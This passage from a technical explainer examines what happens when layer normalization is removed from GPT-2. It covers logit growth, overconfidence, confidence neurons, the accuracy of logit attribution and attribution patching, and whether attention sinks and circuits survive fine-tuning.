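The derivative is the probability-weighted average of the logits minus the correct token's logit. Suppose the correct token leads every other token by at least a margin $m>0$. The other tokens have a combined probability of $1-p_y$, and each of their logits is at least $m$ below the correct token's. They pull the average down by at least $(1-p_y)\,m$, so the derivative is at most $-(1-p_y)\,m$. This is negative, which means that lengthening the vector lowers the loss. A small gradient step will therefore lengthen it. In the example, the average logit is 1.575. If the first token is correct, the derivative is 1.575 − 2 = −0.425, which is below the bound of −0.335.

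Kanavalau and colleagues call the resulting growth "logit chasing" and describe it as unbounded, but their proof covers only tokens that the model already predicts correctly. When the second or third token is correct, the derivative is +0.575 or +1.575 respectively, so training shortens the vector.

To see which tendency wins on average, we can rewrite the derivative using entropy, a measure of how spread out the predicted probabilities are. The entropy is $-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$, which equals $\ln\sum_i e^{z_i}-\sum_i p_i z_i$. Subtracting it from the loss gives

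$$\ell-\text{entropy}=\sum_i p_i z_i-z_y,$$

which is exactly the derivative above. In the example, the entropy is 0.833, and 0.408 − 0.833 = −0.425.

Averaged over many tokens, longer vectors lower the loss as long as the mean entropy is higher than the mean loss, and raise it once the entropy falls below the loss. If the correct tokens follow the model's probabilities, the mean entropy and mean loss are equal and the average derivative is zero. In the example, the three derivatives cancel when weighted by the probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

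Logits can grow without limit only if the model ranks the correct token first almost every time. Ordinary text is too unpredictable for that, unless the model memorizes it. On new text, larger logits eventually increase the cross-entropy loss because the model becomes more confident than its accuracy justifies.

### A fixed target pulls the length back

The substitute anchor is a penalty on the distance between each token's σ and a constant $s$:

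$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{fixed}}=\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\sigma_i-s)^2.$$

In the gated runs, $s$ is a running average of σ that stays frozen once the gate begins to fall. For a single vector with $H$ coordinates, the gradient of σ is $(x-\mu)/(H\sigma)$, so the gradient of that token's penalty is

$$\nabla\big[\lambda(\sigma-s)^2\big]=\frac{2\lambda(\sigma-s)}{H\sigma}\,(x-\mu).$$

This gradient points along the centred vector. A step against it shortens that vector if σ is above the target $s$ and lengthens it if σ is below. The gradient gets larger as σ moves away from $s$.

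The penalty limits the growth of σ without stopping it completely. Suppose the logits are (2, 1, 0) when σ is 10, the target is also 10, and the first token is always correct. With $\lambda=0.1$, the sum of the penalty and the cross-entropy is lowest when σ is about 10.2. With $\lambda=0.01$, which Kanavalau and colleagues used for GPT-2 XL, it is lowest when σ is about 11.8.

The equal-scale penalty of Baroni and colleagues has no such fixed target, so it stays at zero if every σ rises from 10 to 20. With a fixed target of 10 and $\lambda=0.1$, the same rise would produce a penalty of 10.

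In practice, the equal-scale penalty puts some pressure on the model to keep its vectors short, because real tokens never have exactly the same σ. Doubling every σ also doubles the differences between them, which quadruples the penalty. This pressure fades as the penalty makes the σ values more alike.

### Do logits really grow without an anchor?

Kanavalau and colleagues tested this on small TinyStories models (1 to 30 million parameters) that they trained from scratch. During training, they removed only the final normalization from some models and all normalization from others. Without the fixed-target penalty, logits grew rapidly in models without the final normalization. With the penalty, logits grew much less in models without any normalization.

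Gradient sizes showed a similar pattern. Without the penalty, they depended throughout the blocks mainly on whether the model still had its final normalization, and the penalty removed most of this difference. The penalty seems to provide much of the stability that the final normalization would, though perhaps less reliably. Of six 9-million-parameter models trained with the penalty and no remaining normalization, one ended with an unusually high validation loss.

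A model should become more certain as it learns, so larger logits are not necessarily a fault. Kanavalau and colleagues did not measure entropy or calibration, so their experiments do not show whether the extra growth made the models overconfident. They also used the penalty in all their GPT-2 runs, so they observed the growth only in the small TinyStories models.

Their proofs also assume that training can move each vector directly. Training instead changes weights that all tokens share, so lengthening the vector at one position usually affects the vectors at other positions too. The proofs therefore show that training pushes on the scale, but not how much the scale changes.

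### How overconfident are the LN-free models?

Baroni and colleagues noticed the problem while developing their models. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of the predictions fell from 2.86 nats in the original model to 2.53 in the LN-free one. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the model's confidence in its predictions and how often they are correct, also rose. If a model gives its most likely token a probability of 40% in many places, but that token is correct in only 36% of them, those predictions have an error of 0.04.

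The LN-free model's calibration error was 0.034. The paper reports the original model's error as 0.0019, which is outside its 95% confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020 and is almost certainly a misprint for 0.019. If so, removing layer normalization increased the error by about 80%, rather than making it 18 times as large.

Lower entropy alone does not prove overconfidence, and calibration error does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Comparing loss with entropy can help, because an overconfident model's average loss is higher than its average entropy. The LN-free Medium model has an entropy of 2.53 and losses between 2.64 and 2.76 on OpenWebText and the two versions of The Pile, so it is overconfident. The original model has an entropy of 2.86 and losses between 2.52 and 2.81 on the same datasets. If the entropies come from similar text, the original was slightly underconfident,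 so part of the fall in entropy corrected this and the rest made the model overconfident.

These Medium figures compare the LN-free model only with the original, so some of the change could come from fine-tuning. For GPT-2 XL, the smaller evaluation on 1,000 sequences from The Pile-filtered also included the vanilla control. The third column below is the difference between the first two.

| GPT-2 XL | Loss | Entropy | Loss minus entropy | Calibration error |
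|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.542 | 2.396 | 0.146 | 0.022 |
| Vanilla control | 2.540 | 2.358 | 0.182 | 0.022 |
| LN-free | 2.568 | 2.381 | 0.187 | 0.025 |

All three models are overconfident on this text. The gap between loss and entropy is 0.041 nats wider in the LN-free model than in the original, but 0.036 of that also appears in the control. The remaining 0.005 is too small to mean much, because the confidence intervals for the losses extend 0.008 either way. The LN-free model's calibration error is 0.003 higher than the control's.

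The LN-free version of XL is slightly less certain than the control, and most of its change from the original comes from fine-tuning on OpenWebText. Baroni and colleagues therefore go too far when they describe all their LN-free models as significantly overconfident compared with the models that kept LN.

### How confidence neurons use the final LN

The likely cause is the *confidence neurons*, also called entropy neurons. These neurons in the last MLP write long vectors in directions that the unembedding matrix maps almost to zero, so the vectors have little direct effect on the logits. But they raise σ at the final LN, which then shrinks everything else in the stream. This is the effect that $b$ had on $a$ in the four-coordinate example at the beginning.

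Suppose the rest of the stream gives logits of (2, 1, 0) when σ is 10. If a confidence neuron adds a vector that raises σ to 20, the logits become (1, 0.5, 0). The tokens keep the same ranking, but the entropy rises from 0.83 to 1.02, so the model is less certain. With the final scale fixed at 10, the logits would stay at (2, 1, 0) however large a vector the neuron added.

Baroni and colleagues identified these neurons from the weights alone. For a neuron with output vector $w$, they computed

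$$\frac{\lVert w\rVert}{\mathrm{Var}_j\big[\cos(u_j,w)\big]},$$

where $u_j$ is the unembedding vector of token $j$ and the variance runs over the vocabulary. A high score means that the neuron writes a long vector and affects all the logits about equally. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

In GPT-2 Medium, the same three neurons (numbers 1083, 1108 and 3144) had the highest scores in the original, the vanilla control and the LN-free model. This shows only that fine-tuning left their output weights largely unchanged. Baroni and colleagues tested whether the neurons still had any effect by running the models on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens from The Pile-filtered and replacing each neuron's activation with its average. This keeps the neuron's typical contribution but removes its response to the context.

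Replacing any of the three raised the original model's loss, and replacing 3144 raised it most. The effect was weaker in the control and disappeared in the LN-free model. Replacing all three together lowered the original model's entropy by more than 3% but changed its loss by only about 0.1%. Neither measure changed in the LN-free model.

The LN-free result follows almost directly from the algebra. A neuron in the last MLP can affect the output only through the final LN and the unembedding. If the neuron writes in a direction that has no effect through the unembedding, and the scale is fixed, it cannot affect the output. The experiment confirms that these neurons write in such directions and that their influence in the original model depended on σ.

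### Why did the control's neurons weaken too?

The control kept its final LN, so removing that LN can't explain the weakening there. Baroni and colleagues suspected their fine-tuning settings. They also found that, in Small and Medium, fine-tuning slightly reduced the set of directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero. More of the confidence neurons' output might then affect the logits directly, which could interfere with the neurons' usual role. But Baroni and colleagues write in their post that they have no good explanation.

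The LN-free models' unembedding matrices changed in almost the same way as the controls', so this cannot explain the difference between the two. The auxiliary loss could explain part of it, because only the LN-free runs used that loss. Confidence neurons work by giving tokens different values of σ at the final LN. The auxiliary loss penalizes those differences, so it may have suppressed the neurons well before the final LN was removed.

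According to the post, the top three neurons in Small reduce the model's confidence, while those in XL increase it and have only about a tenth of the effect. The paper's appendix is confusing about this reversal. It describes XL as the exception because removing the neurons made the model more confident, but the same happened in Medium, where entropy fell. The post's version fits the other results better.

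### How much do the lost neurons explain?

In Medium, replacing the three neurons lowered the original model's entropy by a little over 3%, or about 0.09 nats. The LN-free model's entropy is 0.33 nats lower than the original's, so these three neurons might account for roughly a quarter of that difference. The true share could be larger, since the last MLP has 4,096 neurons and others may have a similar effect. It could also be smaller, because fine-tuning weakened these three neurons even where LN remained.

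Disabling the top three confidence neurons in the Small control lowered its entropy to about 2.785, the same as the LN-free model's. Losing these neurons could therefore account for all of the lost entropy, but it doesn't account for all of the overconfidence, because the LN-free model's loss was still 0.06 nats higher at the same level of certainty. Baroni and colleagues conclude that the overconfidence has more complex causes than the loss of these neurons.

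If the neurons in XL normally increase certainty, disabling them should make the model less certain, so it cannot explain overconfidence. The LN-free XL does have slightly higher entropy than its control, but the neurons' effect in XL is so weak that this agreement may be a coincidence.

### How much does logit growth explain?

For GPT-2, the evidence for logit growth is only indirect. The equal-scale penalty allows the logits to grow, but Baroni and colleagues have not reported how σ at the final position changed after they removed the last LN. The logits also had little time to grow, because the models trained for at most a few hundred steps after that removal.

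Fine-tuning should correct simple growth in the overall scale of the logits, at least on OpenWebText. If an LN-free model is overconfident on its training text, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss should push its logits back down. The final layer's gain remains trainable, and reducing it slightly would make every prediction less certain. Overconfidence could persist on other text, where the model makes more mistakes than it did in training, or if fine-tuning stopped too soon.

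A more promising explanation is that the model can no longer adjust its confidence well from one token to the next. Confidence neurons were one way to do this. With a fixed scale, the last MLP could instead lower confidence by cancelling part of the vector that the unembedding reads, but the model would have to learn this during a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. Baroni and colleagues suspect that more variable inputs raise the loss, and these inputs may also make earlier layers worse at judging uncertainty.

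Dividing all of an LN-free model's logits by one constant, chosen to minimize its loss on held-out text, could help separate these explanations. If this brings the model's calibration and loss close to the control's, the problem was the overall scale of the logits; otherwise, the errors differ from token to token and no single constant can correct them. Measuring entropy in the gated GPT-2 models would also show whether a fixed target reduces overconfidence. Neither result appears to have been published, and Baroni and colleagues still list the cause of the overconfidence as an open question in their April 2026 slides.

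## Which interpretability methods become more accurate?

Removing every LN layer makes direct logit attribution (DLA) exact, because the final LN is the only nonlinear step between a component's output and its direct effect on the logits. Baroni and colleagues expected the removal to make attribution patching more accurate too, but in the one published test it did not. Both methods estimate how much a component matters to the model's output, but attribution patching also has to approximate the attention layers and MLPs that come after the component.

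### Two measures of a head's contribution

Let $r$ be the residual stream after the last block and $c$ the vector that one attention head added to it. The head's *direct effect* is the change in the logits when we subtract $c$ from $r$ and run the final LN again:

$$\mathrm{DE}(c)=W_U\,\mathrm{LN}_f(r)-W_U\,\mathrm{LN}_f(r-c).$$

All the other components keep the outputs they had while the head was working, so the direct effect leaves out anything the head did through them. DLA instead applies the cached scale $\sigma(r)$ to the head's vector alone. With $C$ as the matrix that subtracts the mean, as before,

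$$\mathrm{DLA}(c)=\frac{1}{\sigma(r)}\,W_U\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,C\,c.$$

In the four-coordinate example from the beginning, $a=(3,1,-1,-3)$, $b=(2,-2,-2,2)$ and $r=a+b=(5,-1,-3,-1)$, with σ = 3. Suppose one token's logit is the first coordinate of the normalized vector, which is 5/3 ≈ 1.667. DLA gives $b$ a contribution of 2/3 ≈ 0.667. But if we remove $b$, σ falls to 2.236 and the logit becomes 3/2.236 ≈ 1.342, so the direct effect of $b$ is only 0.325. If the scale were fixed at 3, removing $b$ would leave a logit of 1, and DLA and the direct effect would both be 0.667.

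| | DLA | Direct effect with LN | Either measure with a fixed scale of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1.000 | 0.667 | 1.000 |
| $b$ | 0.667 | 0.325 | 0.667 |
| Sum | 1.667 | 0.992 | 1.667 |

With layer normalization (LN), the direct logit attribution (DLA) values add up to the logit, but the components' direct effects do not. DLA is therefore a correct way to divide up the logit the model produced. Most people want to use it to predict what would happen without a component, and with LN that prediction is inaccurate. With a fixed scale, DLA is correct for both uses.

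The gap between the two measures has a simple form:

$$\mathrm{DLA}(c)-\mathrm{DE}(c)=\left[\frac{1}{\sigma(r-c)}-\frac{1}{\sigma(r)}\right]W_U\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,C\,(r-c).$$

The head's own vector appears on the right-hand side only through its effect on σ and as a term subtracted from $r$. The change in σ multiplies the logit contribution of everything else in the stream, which can be far larger than the head's. Suppose a head's vector is orthogonal to the rest of the stream and a seventh as long, so that it raises σ by about 1%. If the rest of the stream alone would give the correct token a logit of 10, that 1% lowers the logit by 0.1. A head with a DLA of 0.3 then has a direct effect of 0.2, so DLA is 50% too high even though σ hardly changed.

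### The error in ordinary GPT-2

An error of this size is typical. Baroni and colleagues computed DLA and the direct effect for every attention head in three versions of GPT-2 Small, using the correct token's logit on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens from The Pile-filtered. They summarized the results with a normalized mean absolute error, which is the average absolute difference between the two measures divided by the average absolute direct effect.

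| GPT-2 Small | Error of DLA | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.07% | 29.92% to 66.10% |
| Vanilla control | 57.85% | 38.52% to 74.52% |
| LN-free | 0.00% | 0.00% to 0.00% |

The error of zero was expected, because when the final LN is an affine map, subtracting $c$ before the map gives the same answer as computing $c$'s contribution separately, whatever the weights. It mainly confirms that the code replaced the final LN correctly. The 49% error is the more useful finding, because researchers had used DLA on GPT-2 Small for years without a general figure for how much it differs from the direct effect. The control's error looks larger than the original's, but the intervals overlap so much that the difference could be chance.

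Part of the error may come from an offset that all the logits share, which has no effect on the probabilities. Such an offset also cancels in the difference between two logits, which circuit studies usually track. Baroni and colleagues give the error only for single logits. They also removed each head's output completely. Replacing it with the head's average output would probably change σ less, and the formula above would then give a smaller error.

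DLA's error comes only from the final LN. Kanavalau and colleagues removed every other LN layer from their internal-only GPT-2 models, so those models still have the error. Removing only the final LN would eliminate it.

Even if we know a head's exact direct effect, we can't tell from it what happens when that head is disabled in a running model. Rushing and Nanda, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that when they disabled a head, later components changed their behaviour and partly compensated, by amounts that varied a lot between prompts. The final LN can produce some of this compensation by itself, as in the example, where removing $b$ raises $a$'s contribution from 1 to 1.342. Removing LN eliminates that source of compensation, but later heads and neurons can still change their behaviour in response.

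### Activation patching and its shortcut

Activation patching measures the total effect of a component, including what it does through later layers. A researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one detail and copies a single internal value from one run into the other. A standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI). The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which GPT-2 Small completes with "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the answer is "John". The researcher runs the corrupted prompt, replaces one activation $a_{\text{corr}}$ with its clean value $a_{\text{clean}}$, and measures how far the difference between the two names' logits moves toward the clean answer:

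$$\Delta=f(x_{\text{corr}};\,a\leftarrow a_{\text{clean}})-f(x_{\text{corr}}).$$

Here $f$ is the logit difference. Each patch needs its own run of the model, which becomes expensive when there are many heads and positions to check. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed a first-order approximation:

$$\Delta_{\text{attr}}=\nabla_a f(x_{\text{corr}})\cdot(a_{\text{clean}}-a_{\text{corr}}).$$

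One backward pass gives the gradient for every activation, so two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effects of all the patches. Nanda calculated that for every head and position in GPT-2 XL, on a 100-token prompt, this would be about 30,000 times as fast as running the actual patches. The estimates were meant to produce a shortlist of components to check with actual patches.

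On IOI in GPT-2 Small, Nanda found that the approximation worked well for the outputs of attention heads but poorly for the whole residual stream. The poor results near the last layer were surprising because little computation remains there, so the approximation should have been almost perfect. Nanda blamed LN, calling it "a particularly thorny non-linearity".

### What LN does to the gradient

Because LN's output doesn't depend on the length of its input, the gradient is zero along the direction of the residual stream, as with the final LN. A linear approximation of a patch's effect therefore misses the part of the patch that points along the original stream, even if the patch replaces that stream entirely.

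Suppose the corrupted stream is $a$, the clean one is $b$, and we again measure the first normalized coordinate. Its true value changes from 3/2.236 = 1.342 to 2/2 = 1, a change of −0.342. The patch is $b-a$. Because the gradient is zero along the current stream $a$, removing $a$ contributes nothing to the estimate. Attribution patching therefore predicts a change equal to the first coordinate of $b/2.236$, which is +0.894. This estimate has the wrong sign and more than twice the magnitude of the true change. With a fixed scale of 2.236, the true change and the estimate would both be −0.447.

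Researchers can also treat σ as a constant only when they compute the gradient, which here gives −0.447, fairly close to the true −0.342. This cached-scale workaround doesn't always help, though. *AtP* (2024) analyses when it does. Let the patched vector be ρ times as long as the old one and at an angle θ to it, and measure errors relative to the length of a normalized vector. Leaving aside the mean, the gain and the bias, the two errors are

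$$\text{ordinary gradient: }\sqrt{(1-\cos\theta)^2+(\rho-1)^2\sin^2\theta},\qquad \text{frozen scale: }|\rho-1|.$$

Freezing the scale is exact if the two vectors are equally long. It is also more accurate than the ordinary gradient whenever the angle between them is above 60°, unless the patched vector is more than twice as long as the old one. For a small change, freezing can be much less accurate. If the angle is 10° and the new vector is 20% longer, the ordinary error is 0.04 and the frozen error is 0.20, because freezing keeps the extra length that the real LN cancels. In an LN-free model, there is no need to choose between the two methods, since the scale is constant in the real computation as well.

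So there was a good case that LN caused much of the error, at least for large patches.

### The test on 480 prompts

Baroni and colleagues compared exact and approximate patching in the original GPT-2 Small, the vanilla control and the LN-free model. They used 480 IOI prompts with different names, places and objects, and paired each prompt with versions that put the names in every possible order. All prompts had the same length and the names in the same positions. The patches replaced the residual stream before each block, where LN should make the approximation least accurate.

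Each layer's score is the total absolute error of attribution patching over all token positions in the control, minus the same total in the LN-free model. A positive score means that attribution patching was more accurate without LN. The average score over layers was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082, in units of normalized logit difference. If the 12 layers were independent, the standard error would be about 0.024, putting the average roughly one standard error below zero. The real uncertainty is larger because neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream. The data are consistent with no change, a slight loss of accuracy or a very small gain.

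Averaging over layers may obscure a gain in the last ones. Patching the residual stream after the final block leaves only the final LN and the unembedding. Both are affine in an LN-free model, so attribution patching of a logit difference must be exact at that point. Patching before the last block also leaves one attention layer and one MLP, which are nonlinear, and patching before the first block leaves 12 of each. Any benefit should therefore be greatest near the end of the network, and per-layer scores would be more informative than their mean.

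The test also covers only one task, one model size and one kind of patch. It does not include attention heads, where attribution patching already worked fairly well, so LN could have caused less error there.

### What limits attribution patching?

Baroni and colleagues conclude in their post about the project that other nonlinearities, such as softmax and the MLPs, must be the main limit on the accuracy of gradient-based estimates. Softmax can make these estimates far too small. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens, and the one that matters has a score 5 below the other's, which gives it an attention weight of 0.007. A patch that raises the score by 10 increases the weight to 0.993, a gain of 0.99. The linear estimate of that gain is only 0.07, because the slope at the starting point is so small.

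In the LN-free model, the error must come from the softmax in the attention layers, the multiplication of attention weights by values, or the activation function in the MLPs, because these are the only nonlinear steps left before the logits. This explanation is less certain for the original model, because fine-tuning changed the weights. Removing LN may have eliminated one source of error while the others grew. With a fixed scale, a patched vector reaches the next attention layer or MLP at its full length, which could change attention scores and neuron inputs enough to increase the error from the remaining nonlinear steps. If the two effects were similar in size, the average change in error would also be near zero.

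Testing this doesn't require any fine-tuning. In the original model, we could hold every σ at its corrupted-run value during both the exact patch and the approximation. If the error hardly changed, LN was never an important source of it. If the error fell sharply, the null result would need another explanation. In the LN-free model, holding the attention weights fixed in both computations would leave the MLPs as the only nonlinearity, so any remaining error would come from them. I know of no report of either experiment.

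Later work points away from LN, at least for smaller patches. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, wrote the error as a Taylor expansion. With $\delta=a_{\text{clean}}-a_{\text{corr}}$ and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the metric,

$$\Delta-\Delta_{\text{attr}}=\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta+\text{higher-order terms}.$$

They found that the curvature of the patched neuron was almost uncorrelated with the curvature of the whole network (r = 0.04), so most of the error comes from how later layers respond. They assume that LN is one of the nearly linear parts of that path, but did not measure it separately. This assumption is plausible for a single head or neuron, because patching one changes only a small part of the residual stream.

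Computing the quadratic term takes one more backward pass. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, including this term reduced the error for the five most important components from 18% to 12%. Splitting the patch into five smaller steps reduced the error to 3%. For a researcher who only wants better patching estimates, this approach is more promising than removing LN, and it doesn't change the model's weights.

The error may also be concentrated in a few components. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that four components accounted for 80% of the error in an experiment on GPT-2. Comparing the components with the largest errors in the control and the LN-free model would show whether removing LN left the same errors in place or replaced them with new ones.

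### Which other methods should gain?

The algebra that makes DLA exact also applies wherever a component reads from the residual stream through a fixed scale. A neuron's input, before its activation function, becomes a sum of what each earlier component wrote, and removing one term leaves the others unchanged. An attention score becomes a sum with one term for each pairing of a component that wrote to the query's token with one that wrote to the key's. These direct effects between components are exact even in the internal-only models, where DLA is not. They are exact only up to the next softmax or activation function, so this holds for single links in a circuit but not for the whole path from input to output.

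Methods based on learned features should also become somewhat more accurate. A transcoder is a small network that reproduces an MLP's output using features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers use transcoders to draw graphs of how features influence one another. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the simplified model behind such a graph freezes both the attention patterns and the normalization denominators. An LN-free model has no denominators to freeze, so the strength of a link no longer depends on each token's σ. It still depends on the attention patterns, and the transcoders still reproduce the MLPs imperfectly.

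Removing layer normalization could make sparse autoencoders, which rebuild an activation vector from a few active features, less accurate. If the rebuilt vector is 10% too short, for example, layer normalization would correct its length, but a fixed scale passes the error on to the next component.

Heimersheim hoped that LN-free models would let researchers combine sparse features into an account of how a whole model works, but Baroni and colleagues left the effect on sparse feature circuits to future work. Researchers often use attribution patching to decide which features matter in those circuits. Attribution patching did not become more accurate when LN was removed, so the circuits may not either. No published study seems to have trained the same autoencoders or transcoders on an LN-free model and its vanilla control, then compared how well the resulting graphs predict the effect of removing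 a feature.

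## Does the fine-tuned model still work like the original?

The fine-tuned models work only partly like the originals. They predict ordinary text about as well, but fine-tuned GPT-2 no longer builds a huge vector at the first token, which was a prominent internal pattern in the original. How much else changed is largely unknown, because nobody seems to have traced the same circuit through both models.

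"Works like the original" could mean that both models make the same predictions, or that the same heads and neurons do the same jobs in both. A researcher who uses an LN-free model as a stand-in for the released GPT-2 needs to know only whether a particular finding is true of GPT-2 too. It may not be, even if the models are mostly alike, because the finding may concern one of the parts that changed.

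### Similar loss, similar predictions?

The two models' predictions could differ even though the gap in loss is small. If one model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 at one position and 0.1 at the next, and another model does the reverse, both have a mean loss of 1.50 nats. A direct test would compare the predictions token by token, for example by counting how often both models rank the same token first. Baroni and colleagues compared average loss, entropy and calibration, which could all match while many individual predictions differ.

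Loss is an even weaker guide to the model's internal mechanisms. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* unintentionally illustrates this with its own LN-free model, on the task of choosing between a single and a double closing quotation mark. Disabling the components selected for this task raised the loss on OpenWebText by about 0.03 nats, but agreement with the correct answers fell to 93.75%. Removing LN from GPT-2 Medium or XL raises loss on the same dataset by about as much, so an increase of that size could hide damage to a specific mechanism.

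### The first token's vector stops growing

Baroni and colleagues measured the length of the residual stream vectors in GPT-2 Medium on 1,000 sequences from The Pile-filtered. With LN, the first token's vector grows from about 500 to 3,600, mostly in attention layer 3, and shrinks again in the last few layers. In the LN-free model, it stays between about 300 and 500 at every depth, much like other tokens' vectors. The jump also disappears in Small, where it normally happens in layer 2, and in XL, where it is spread over layers 7 to 13.

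The disappearance of the large first-token vector is the clearest evidence that the internals changed. Fine-tuning on OpenWebText alone did not cause it, because the vanilla control for Medium still has the vector. The auxiliary loss did not cause it either, because the vector also disappeared in runs without that loss.

That leaves the fixed scale as the likely cause. With a constant that suits ordinary tokens, a first-token vector of length 3,600 would still be about seven times too long after scaling. Fine-tuning evidently solved this by changing the weights so that the large vector never forms.

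### Most attention sinks survive

The large first-token vector usually occurs alongside *attention sinks*. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to retrieve still has to attend to something. In many heads, most of that attention goes to the first token, whatever it is.

Baroni and colleagues counted a head as a sink if the first token received at least 30% of its attention. In a 512-token sequence, evenly spread attention would give the first token about 1.3% on average. By this measure, 55.3% of the heads in the original GPT-2 Medium were sinks (about 212 of 384), compared with 45.3% (about 174) in the LN-free model. The number of sinks fell by less than a fifth, even though the peak length of the first token's vector fell by a factor of seven or more.

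The confidence intervals for the two rates do not overlap, so the drop is unlikely to be noise in the test text. Its cause is less certain because no sink rate has been published for the vanilla control, and ordinary fine-tuning may account for some of the drop. The 30% threshold also obscures how much each head changed. A head whose first-token attention fell from 90% to 35% would still count as a sink, while one that fell from 31% to 29% would not.

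In their post about the project, Baroni and colleagues suggest that the models have other ways to favour the first token, which do not depend on the length of its vector. This is plausible because LN removes a vector's length before any head reads it, so a head in the original model can recognize the first token only by the direction of its vector.

A very long vector can help by fixing that direction. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) studied massive activations, which are extreme values in a few coordinates of a few tokens' vectors. They found that normalization in Llama and Qwen models turns these vectors into nearly constant inputs, which the models can use to create sinks. Suppose the first token's own content has length 500 and a layer adds a fixed vector of length 3,565 at right angles to it. The total length is then 3,600, so the content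 makes up only 14% of the normalized vector's length. Later heads therefore receive almost the same input whatever the first word is.

In the LN-free model, the first token's vector has an ordinary length and is divided by a constant suited to vectors of that length, so it reaches the heads at about the same size as it did under LN. The heads could keep attending to it with only modest changes to their weights if its direction is still distinctive. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding, and the one for the first position could make the direction distinctive. This is a guess, but it would explain why so many sinks remain without the large vector.

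Sun and colleagues also found that changing how a model is normalized can suppress massive activations while leaving attention sinks in place. They could suppress either one without making the model worse at language modelling, and concluded that the two occur together largely because of how modern transformers are built.

Ablation experiments in Llama seem to suggest the opposite. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) removed the first MLP's contribution to the first token in LLaMA3 8B, which kept that token's vector at an ordinary length. The share of heads acting as sinks fell from 85–100% to zero. The model wasn't retrained after the removal, so GPT-2 might also lose its sinks at first and rebuild them during fine-tuning.

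Another possibility is that GPT-2's sinks never depended much on the large vector. Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning in the Attention Propagator*, removed the sink from Llama-3-8B by clamping three coordinates, but reports that two models with LN, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-410m, create their sinks elsewhere in the network. One could help decide between these explanations by shrinking the first token's vector in the original GPT-2 Medium, without fine-tuning, and then counting the sinks.

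Even an unchanged sink rate would not show that the heads still do the same jobs, because for some heads, a sink rate measured on ordinary text mostly captures what they do when they are not needed. Li found that several of the strongest sinks in GPT-2 Small are dormant induction heads, which help the model continue a sequence it has seen before. On generic text, 79% to 97% of their attention goes to the first token. When a random sequence repeats, their attention moves to the matching part of the first copy.

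### How strong is the evidence that the rest stayed the same?

The fine-tuned models probably kept many of the original mechanisms, because the fine-tuning was short. The four runs used between 0.3% and 1% as much data as the original training, which leaves little time to develop new circuits. But 500 steps were enough to eliminate the first-token pattern in Medium. The original weights also fail when all the scales are fixed, so fine-tuning must have changed something important. We can't tell from the length of training which mechanisms survived.

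The patching experiment on indirect object identification (IOI) provides better evidence because it tests causal effects. At each layer and position, swapping the residual stream between prompts had similar effects in the original GPT-2 Small, the control and the LN-free model. Information about the names therefore seems to move between positions at about the same depth in all three.

However, the residual stream combines the output of every earlier component, so the patching profile could stay the same even if one head in a block now performed another's function. The experiment also covers only one task, IOI, in the smallest model. It is therefore stronger evidence that information flows similarly on IOI than that individual heads work similarly.

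The matching confidence neurons are the weakest of these three pieces of evidence. The same neurons stand out by their output weights in every version, but in the LN-free models they have almost no effect. Anyone who identified them from their weights alone would wrongly conclude that they still work as they did in the original.

As a reason for optimism, Heimersheim cites Kissane and colleagues (2024), who found that sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually also work on its chat version. But chat training leaves the normalization layers in place. In the LN-free model, an autoencoder trained on the original GPT-2 Medium would receive first-token vectors about a seventh of their former length, though it might still work well on other tokens. Applying the same autoencoder to the vanilla control and the LN-free model would show how much of any error comes from removing LN.

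### What would a proper comparison look like?

No published study appears to compare a circuit head by head in an LN-free model and its original. Baroni and colleagues do not include this comparison among the three questions for follow-up work in their April 2026 slides. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* examines circuits closely in its LN-free model but does not repeat the analysis in the original model with LN.

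IOI in GPT-2 Small would be a good test case, because Wang and colleagues mapped a circuit of 26 attention heads for it in the original model in 2022. The comparison could go as follows:

1. Fine-tune several vanilla controls and several LN-free models, changing the order of the training data each time.
2. Patch the output of each of the 144 heads in every model, and measure the exact effect on the difference between the two names' logits. Direct logit attribution would be unsuitable, because its error disappears in the LN-free models and would make the heads look different even if they were not.
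3. Disable the known circuit as a group, then disable smaller groups of heads within it.
4. Repeat the measurements on prompts that played no part in choosing the heads or groups.

The main result would be how much the LN-free models differ from the original, compared with how much the controls do. Each kind needs several runs because two fine-tuning runs may produce somewhat different circuits even if both keep LN.

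*Towards Verifiable Transformers* shows why the last two steps matter. When the study disabled two heads from the quotation-mark circuit together, the LN-free model was still correct on 1,256 of 1,280 prompts because it had a backup route. Disabling the whole selected circuit left only 710 correct. If removing LN strengthened or weakened such a backup, a head's apparent importance in single-head tests could change even though its function had not.

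A circuit that looks identical in two models on a small set of prompts might differ on others, so it also helps to compare the models on new prompts. In the same study, a circuit for choosing closing brackets worked on every prompt used to select it but failed on 9 of 256 new ones.

Another test would be to replace one head's output in the LN-free model with the same head's output from the original model on the same prompt. If the LN-free model's answer barely changes, the two heads probably write interchangeable information. A large change would be harder to interpret, because the head might do the same job in both models but write its result in a different direction or at a different scale.

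If the heads matched about as well as they do in the controls, researchers could reasonably apply conclusions about IOI from the LN-free model to the original, but they would still need evidence for other tasks. If the models solved IOI equally well with different heads, a circuit found in the LN-free model would describe only that model.

### Does removal show that LN does little?

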